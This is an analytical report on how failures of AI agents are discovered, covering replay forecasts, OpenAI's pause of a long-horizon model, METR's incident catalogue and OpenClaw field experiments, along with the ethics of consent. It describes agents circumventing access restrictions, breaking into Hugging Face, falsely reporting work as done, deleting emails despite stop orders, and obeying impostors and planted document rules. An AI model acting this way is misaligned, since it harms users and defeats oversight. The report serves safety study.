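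The researchers then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked which was real. Without the extra material, it chose the simulated session as the real one only 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, about the same as guessing. Because GPT-5.4 had also written the tool results, it may have overlooked flaws that another judge would notice. A replay in which GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions provides better evidence, because the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real ones.

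Staff sessions are still a narrow sample of agent use, because they come from people who build AI systems, and only from projects for which OpenAI had the complete code. A car rental company that lets an agent manage its bookings has different systems and different things to lose.

#### Later releases

OpenAI has since made the method part of its safety reports. But according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the replay setup had changed too much for the company to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. Without that check, the forecasts are much less useful, because readers can't use them to judge whether to trust the next ones. OpenAI says it will prioritize such checks in future.

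OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well be better behaved, but the card also reports that it is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. The graders in the original study read models' written reasoning to detect dishonesty. If the newer graders do too, part of the drop could come from misbehaviour becoming harder to detect.

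### Replaying public conversations instead

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a dataset of chats from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI tested this with 100,000 WildChat conversations and three GPT-5 models. Forecasts of how often the models would misbehave were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

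Old conversations can reveal faults in newer models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat, a public set of conversations that predates the model, at about the same rate as in real use. An outsider could therefore have found the fault.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grading model, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error rose much more for one category, in which a model hides its uncertainty.

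The forecasts were least accurate for the behaviours most relevant to agents, such as misreporting finished work or promising to continue a task in the background. Sheahan and Carroll write that errors in these six categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6, since these six make up most of the categories in that average. A separate statistical comparison also found significantly larger errors for the six, so the forecasts do seem to be worse there, though it is unclear by how much.

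It is also what one would expect from the data. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Almost nothing in them resembles an agent working for hours with a company's files.

Public conversations make it possible to compare developers on equal terms. Sheahan and Carroll gave the same 10,000 prompts to 15 models from four developers and used an OpenAI model to look for any misbehaviour in the replies. They then ranked the models. Eleven of them also appear in a ranking made with Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial test conversations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll warn that their judge may have favoured OpenAI's models, and that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults rather than dangerous ones.

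An outsider can run such a replay but can't determine how accurate it is without the private conversations. Only the developer could establish that WildChat forecasts are usually off by a factor of two or three, and the two people who wrote the WildChat post both work on OpenAI's own research. They ask other developers to test public data against their own private records in the same way.

### A model withdrawn from internal use

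A replay can only cover situations that arose with an earlier model. In 2026, OpenAI had a model that could work unattended for much longer than its predecessors, and had used it to disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The company let its own staff use the model, with limits and monitoring.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that earlier models generally stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them. This model often kept trying, and in some cases it worked around the restriction. In one task, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub. The model worked around restrictions on outside access and posted the results on GitHub.

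OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour, so the company paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It added a monitor that reads the whole session, because a series of actions can add up to something forbidden even if each one looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

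Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a command that would have stopped every program the model was allowed to stop on its machine. It timed out before it could run, but someone with work in progress on that machine might have rated it as more severe.

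This replay is useful evidence that OpenAI had dealt with the known failures. It is much weaker evidence about other failures, because the company had designed the safeguards with these cases in mind. Tests built from incidents have a similar weakness, because a developer can improve a model until it passes them and the model may still fail in a slightly different situation. OpenAI says that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, but it gives no figures.

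Six days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI amended it to clarify which of the alignment tests it had built after training, and how one test related to the training and to an earlier incident. OpenAI also added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

By 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The account doesn't give the number of users or sessions, or the number of failures before the pause. If users had run 1,000 sessions without a serious failure after OpenAI restored access, for example, the rule of three would still allow a serious failure rate of up to 3 in 1,000.

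Limited use also did not keep all the effects inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants had already seen the method in it, and six later record submissions cited it. One came from an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, in which the model found the post and used its ideas. The post revealed a faster way to train a small language model, but a leaked password would have been just as hard to take back.

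### Does this support mass deployment?

OpenAI concludes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". By this it means releasing a model in steps and using what goes wrong to improve the tests and safeguards before more people get access. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer also has to watch the model in use and be able to withdraw it.

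The case supports that argument well, but it doesn't show that millions of users are needed. OpenAI found these failures before any customer had the model because it was monitoring a limited group, had records to investigate and could cut off access. A designed field experiment has the same advantages. The GitHub post occurred during an internal evaluation in which OpenAI had set the task.

Defenders of learning from use can reply that the failure was still a surprise. The benchmark measures how efficiently a model can train another one, and OpenAI doesn't suggest that anyone ran it to see where the model would post its results. A short test of whether the model obeys a posting rule would probably have missed the problem too, since the model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions. The failure seems to have come to light because the model had a long, realistic task and people could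 see everything it did, both of which are possible on a small scale.

The number of users matters more when failures are rare. Suppose an agent causes serious damage in 1 session in 10,000. If 10,000 people try it three times each, there is a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once, and about three people will be harmed. If 40 million people each run one session in the first week, about 4,000 will be harmed. A small release with good monitoring can reveal a failure of this frequency while harming far fewer people.

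If the rate is instead 1 in 10 million, the 30,000 trial sessions have only a 0.3% chance of producing the damage, while mass use would produce about four cases a week. A limited release therefore can't replace wide use for finding failures this rare, and the developer needs to keep monitoring after the wider release to catch them.

The choice of early users also affects which failures turn up in a limited release. A developer's own staff mostly write code and do research, and they know better than most people what an agent might get wrong. They may never give it the tasks that a hotel or an insurance office would. They may also use a different version of the product from the one customers use, as happened with Claude Code at Anthropic. Including a few customers from each line of work would make the release more informative, but those customers would bear the risk.

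OpenAI went further with Astra. In August it paused parts of its work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. Astra had to pass alignment tests before it was used inside the company, and access was then restricted for a period. Before the public launch, OpenAI said a group of testers would get Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first. The company also monitors all outside use in which Astra operates tools. This monitoring brings some of the advantages of a small trial to mass use, but an agent can still do damage before a monitor reacts.

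The phrase "iterative deployment" also covers much wider releases. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI uses it for a public launch that started with strict safeguards, which the company planned to adjust as it learned from real use. These safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cybersecurity activity as before. This may be a sensible way to launch a product, but the July account isn't evidence for it, because the first people to encounter those failures were inside one company rather than customers using a public release.

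OpenAI is also the only source for most of this. It chose which failures to describe and judged how severe they were, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that releasing models makes them safer. The forecasting study is easier to trust because it reports its failed forecasts alongside the successful ones, while the July account has no comparable figures.

Both methods also depend on users, since Deployment Simulation needs records of what people did with an earlier model and a limited release needs people willing to go first. Neither can show how an agent might fail in a new use before someone tries it. If no hospital had yet let an agent change drug orders, for example, there would be no sessions to replay, and the first hospital to allow it would be testing the agent on its own patients.

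## What each source found first, missed or could not explain

The evaluator METR scores agent incidents from tests and from real use on the same scale. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR collected them for a May 2026 risk report on agents used inside AI companies. METR says it updates the list as it finds new cases, but the total is still 44, the same as in the report, so the list doesn't appear to include the break-ins that developers and testers disclosed that summer.

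METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) defines two scores for each incident. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, for example by breaking out of an isolated environment. Deception covers steps to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. METR first puts each incident into one of four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. A Claude model then scores the incident within its tier.

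METR's own tests supplied 18 of the incidents, and companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, and METR believes that most of these happened during real use. Anthropic described 21 of them in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, OpenAI described three in a blog post, and none came from customers. A developer that publishes nothing about its incidents adds none to this part of the list, so the counts don't show how often each company's agents misbehave.

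The catalogue's split between tests and real use is no more informative. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its tests to be cheating, but listed only the cases it found most interesting after a quick review. If it had listed 100 of them, tests would account for 79% of the catalogue instead of 41%. These tests also aren't designed field experiments, because they don't put an agent into a live setting.

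METR warns that much more severe incidents may exist that companies didn't report or catch. The agent didn't effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs in any of the 44 cases, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of them. But an agent that erased evidence would be less likely to end up on the list. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, quotes an Axios report from September that called the problem "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were then examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Many of these may be trivial, but the 44 cases are clearly a small selection.

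### Six failure modes compared

METR's catalogue covers deliberate overreach, but an agent can also lose its owner's money without disobeying anyone. OpenClaw, the open-source program that Shapira and colleagues used in *Agents of Chaos*, starts its agent every 30 minutes by default to check for tasks. The technology site Notebookcheck describes a user whose agent sent about 120,000 tokens of stored text to the model at each check, which cost about $0.75. The roughly 25 checks in one night would have cost about $19, and a month of checks would cost about $1,080.

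Other failures happen only when several agents interact. Shapira and colleagues saw an agent named Flux read its own messages in a shared chat channel, mistake them for messages from a second copy of itself, and post its source code there to compare. In July 2026, thousands of agents in an internal OpenAI safety test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). METR researcher Ajeya Cotra told Axios that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the test's answers.

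The table compares what different sources have shown about six failure modes.

| Failure mode | Who or what showed it, and when | Rate | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking instructions | News reports (Replit, July 2025); bug reports (2025); session logs (2024 to 2026) | 38% of failures in session logs, but no rate per use | Usually unknown |
| Reporting unfinished work as done | Bug reports (2025); session logs (2024 to 2026); OpenAI's records (2025 to 2026); Shapira and colleagues (February 2026) | Severe overselling in 1.8% of volunteered coding sessions; false claims of completion in 0.26% of ChatGPT replies | Unclear from the log in about half of cases |
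| Destructive commands | News reports (July 2025, April 2026); 134 bug reports (2025); Shapira and colleagues (February 2026) | Damage that was hard to reverse in about 1 session in 1,900, based on 11 uncertain cases | Missing safeguards often known; the reason for the agent's choice unknown |
| Obeying people other than the owner | Anthropic's shop (spring 2025); Shapira and colleagues (February 2026) | None | Likely cause known for one impersonation |
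| Slow financial loss | Anthropic's shop (spring 2025); a bug report about a cloud bill (2025); Notebookcheck | None | A default setting, in the OpenClaw case |
| Trouble between agents | Anthropic's shop (2025); Shapira and colleagues (February 2026); OpenAI's internal test (July 2026) | None | Known for Flux, which didn't recognise its own messages |

Rough estimates of frequency exist only for broken instructions, false reports and destructive commands. These failures can occur when one person works with one agent, the situation that volunteered coding logs record. The logs seldom include a second agent or a stranger giving orders, and they usually end before any bill arrives. Much of the evidence on other failures comes from experiments, because researchers deliberately included customers, strangers and several agents. The experiments haven't measured how common those failures are in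 ordinary use.

Researchers who run an experiment can't always explain its results. One agent that Shapira and colleagues tested used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. It repeatedly stopped with an "unknown error" while answering questions on sensitive topics, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong media owner Jimmy Lai. The researchers blame the model's provider, but only the provider has the records to confirm this.

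Outsiders who come across an agent may not know whose it is. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* publishes notable cases of agents active on the public internet. One entry from October 2026 describes possible agent searches of five historical newspaper archives and lists the model and operator as unknown. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called for independent root-cause investigations with broad access to records, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

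### Had OpenClaw users already reported these failures?

*Agents of Chaos* lets us test whether ordinary users find failures before researchers do, because the public was running the same software, OpenClaw. According to ClawDocs' *Security Overview*, an unofficial guide, scans on 9 February 2026 found more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations exposed on the internet. Shapira and colleagues had six agents and published dated logs, so readers can compare the agents' failures with earlier public reports.

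One of the failures was already known in December 2025, when OpenClaw's developer published security notes for the project, then called Clawdis. According to OpenClaw's *Security* (2025), a friendly tester asked the agent on its first day to list everything in the owner's home folder, and the agent posted the whole list in a group chat. The developer advised owners to let only approved people message the agent. By 3 February, an agent in the experiment had also listed its owner's files for someone else.

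Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reported a related failure on 4 February. Software engineer Chris Boyd had given his agent access to his text messages, and it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts. The experiment's hour-long exchange between two agents, which researchers had staged, came four days later.

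A closer match to Boyd's case occurred while Shapira and colleagues were setting up their agents. They told one to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to emails it had already answered. They hadn't told it when to stop, and eventually limited it to unread emails. Boyd blamed the software, which he called "glued together haphazardly" in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). He changed its code to reduce the risks.

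ClawDocs also says that on 5 February the security company Zenity Labs published an attack that used a Google document to plant lasting instructions in an OpenClaw agent. On 11 February, a participant in the experiment similarly persuaded an agent to keep a link to a "constitution" that he could edit, then added rules for invented holidays. Following these rules, the agent tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

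It isn't clear who first found that an agent would accept an impostor as its owner. Gu (2026) sorted 190 security advisories about OpenClaw and found identity spoofing among the attack methods. But that study and the experiment both date from February 2026, and an advisory about spoofing could describe a different weakness.

| Failure in the experiment | Date | Earlier public report |
|---|---|---|
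| Listing the owner's files for someone else | By 3 February | Yes, from the developer in December 2025 |
| Making ever larger concessions to a person who complained | 5 to 6 February | None known |
| Wiping its own email setup and wrongly reporting a secret as deleted | 7 February | None known |
| Exchanging messages with no stopping point | 8 February | A related case, from a user on 4 February |
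| Revealing private details in a forwarded email | 8 February | None known |
| Accepting an impostor as its owner | 10 February | Unclear |
| Following rules planted in an outside document | 11 February | A similar attack, from a security company on 5 February |

Only one of the three earlier reports came from ordinary use. The others came from a developer's informal test and from security researchers. This is weak evidence that users hadn't seen the remaining failures, because they may have described them in bug reports or private chats that nobody has matched with the experiment. The dates also slightly favour the experiment, because its failures are dated from when its researchers saw them, not when the public could read about them.

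Willison and Krebs on Security (2026) both recount a well-known case from later that month. Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told an OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting her emails in bulk and ignored the orders to stop that she sent from her phone, so she had to run to the computer. This was a different failure from the similar-looking case of the wiped email setup in the experiment, where the agent did ask for confirmation but asked the wrong person.

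### Are field experiments redundant?

The best arguments for relying on ordinary use are its scale and variety. Krebs on Security quotes the security company Snyk on users of OpenClaw, whose mascot is a lobster, "running entire companies through a lobster-themed AI". The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied rarely scheduled work for themselves and kept asking for detailed instructions, so their experiment may be of little use for understanding agents that run unattended for days.

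But more users don't help with failures that none of them can see, such as the false claim that the secret email was gone.

Critics also say experiments are unrealistic. *Scheming in the wild* argues that tests for scheming, where an AI system covertly pursues goals its users don't share, can produce behaviour that may never occur in real settings. Transluce used records of natural use for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, partly because models can't mistake real work for a test.

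Yue's experience supports the critics. She first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well enough that she trusted it with her real one, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. She believes the larger inbox triggered compaction, and the summary that replaced the agent's earlier history could have left out her instruction to confirm.

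That is a good argument against small tests, but an experiment on a full-sized copy of the inbox could have triggered the same failure without destroying anything that mattered. Yue's screenshots alone aren't enough to check her explanation, but researchers could check it by running the agent on the copy with and without compaction.

Experiments can also go out of date quickly. During the two weeks of *Agents of Chaos*, an OpenClaw update on 10 February fixed errors in scheduled jobs. But published studies of bug reports and session logs are no more current. Only a developer that reads its own records as they come in learns about the latest model from mass use, and it may not share what it finds.

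Mass use seems cheaper for a company than hiring testers, because customers report the failures, but those customers also bear the losses, as PocketOS and its clients did. Explaining an incident also takes work. Axios reports that three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand the Hugging Face break-in.

#### What experiments offer in return

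Early warning is the main advantage that experiments can have over mass use. OpenAI's decision to pause internal use of a model before any customer had it is much better evidence for this advantage than *Agents of Chaos*. Shapira and colleagues describe their method as a way to find weaknesses before large-scale deployment, but the public was already using OpenClaw on a large scale.

Experimenters can also count every attempt, but don't always. AISI's cybersecurity test has a clear rate because the institute reported the total number of runs. Several participants in the study by Shapira and colleagues tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, but the study didn't document every unsuccessful attack, so readers can't calculate how often impersonation works. METR's catalogue lists more than 100 cheating solutions but doesn't give the number of attempts they came from.

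The ability to change the conditions is harder to replace with mass use. When the participant who wrote the "constitution" told the agent to follow it, the agent refused about half the time. He then reworded the rules, sometimes using what the agent had said in its refusal, and the agent eventually complied in every case. A single customer report of a refusal would have made the agent look safer than it was. But this was not a careful comparison, because he changed the wording as he went and didn't test each version a fixed number of times.

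Researchers can also publish their logs more freely than developers can. The private details in the forwarded email were invented, so Shapira and colleagues could show exactly what the agent disclosed. A customer's log of the same failure would contain real private details, and the agent's developer would have good reason not to publish it.

An experiment adds least when researchers give a popular agent ordinary tasks and watch for failures, because millions of users are already doing that. It adds much more when they check the agent's claims against independent evidence, change one condition at a time, or test a use that customers haven't tried yet.

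### Consent and who bears the cost

Even if mass use eventually revealed every failure, customers shouldn't necessarily be the ones to find them. People who join an experiment can agree to its risks, but someone who signs up for a software service usually doesn't think of it as a test. Van de Poel (2015) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that introducing a technology is a kind of experiment on society if people have little practical experience with it.

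Volunteers in medical research normally give informed consent, but Van de Poel sees three problems with requiring this for new technology. It may be impossible to identify everyone who could be affected. Asking each of them for permission would give every individual a veto, however much others stood to benefit. And nobody can fully inform people about risks that are still unknown.

van de Poel therefore proposes 16 conditions based on the ethics of experiments on people. One is that developers should first use all other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, including laboratory and field tests. This is a direct answer to the claim that experiments are redundant: if a trial on a copied inbox could reveal that an agent deletes emails, it is wrong to learn this from a customer who loses real ones. Other conditions require developers to monitor the technology, expand its use gradually,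 be able to stop it, inform the people affected and let them withdraw. If harm can't be reversed, the people harmed should receive compensation.

In January 2026, OpenClaw's documentation warned users that the software was "both a product and an experiment" and that no setup was perfectly secure (*Security*, 2026). An owner who read this had some idea of the risk and could stop using the agent at any time. But Boyd's wife and the random contacts who received his agent's messages got no warning and had no chance to refuse. The same was true of people who went to collect a rental car and found that PocketOS's records were gone.

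Customers also benefit from agents, so it isn't necessarily unfair for them to bear some of the risk. How that risk is distributed is harder to defend, because early users lose data or money, while the developer learns from their reports and earns revenue, and later users get a safer product. A refund like the one Replit promised Lemkin helps correct this, but only if the user notices the failure and the company accepts responsibility.

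Designed experiments don't automatically meet van de Poel's conditions either. The participants in *Agents of Chaos* were volunteers, but one agent named six researchers in a public post without asking them. On 19 February, a researcher posing as the agent's owner had it send a false accusation against a made-up person to its email contacts. Several people in the lab wrote to her within minutes to ask about the message.

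AISI's cybersecurity tests exposed people to risk without their knowledge. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had no purpose-built system to monitor the tests in real time, which falls short of van de Poel's conditions on monitoring and containing risk. Agents in a safety test by the company Trajectory Labs also probed the website of Epoch AI, which had no part in the test.

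It is still easier to limit harm and identify who caused it in a small experiment than across millions of separate uses. Identifying who is responsible does not settle whether they have to pay. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI acknowledged that the breach was serious but called the suit "completely without merit".

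At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Josh Hawley suggested the rule "if you break it, you pay for it" for developers. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, replied that existing laws might offer some ways to make them pay. The lawsuit seeks a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. It doesn't seek damages, so it wouldn't compensate anyone for harm already done.
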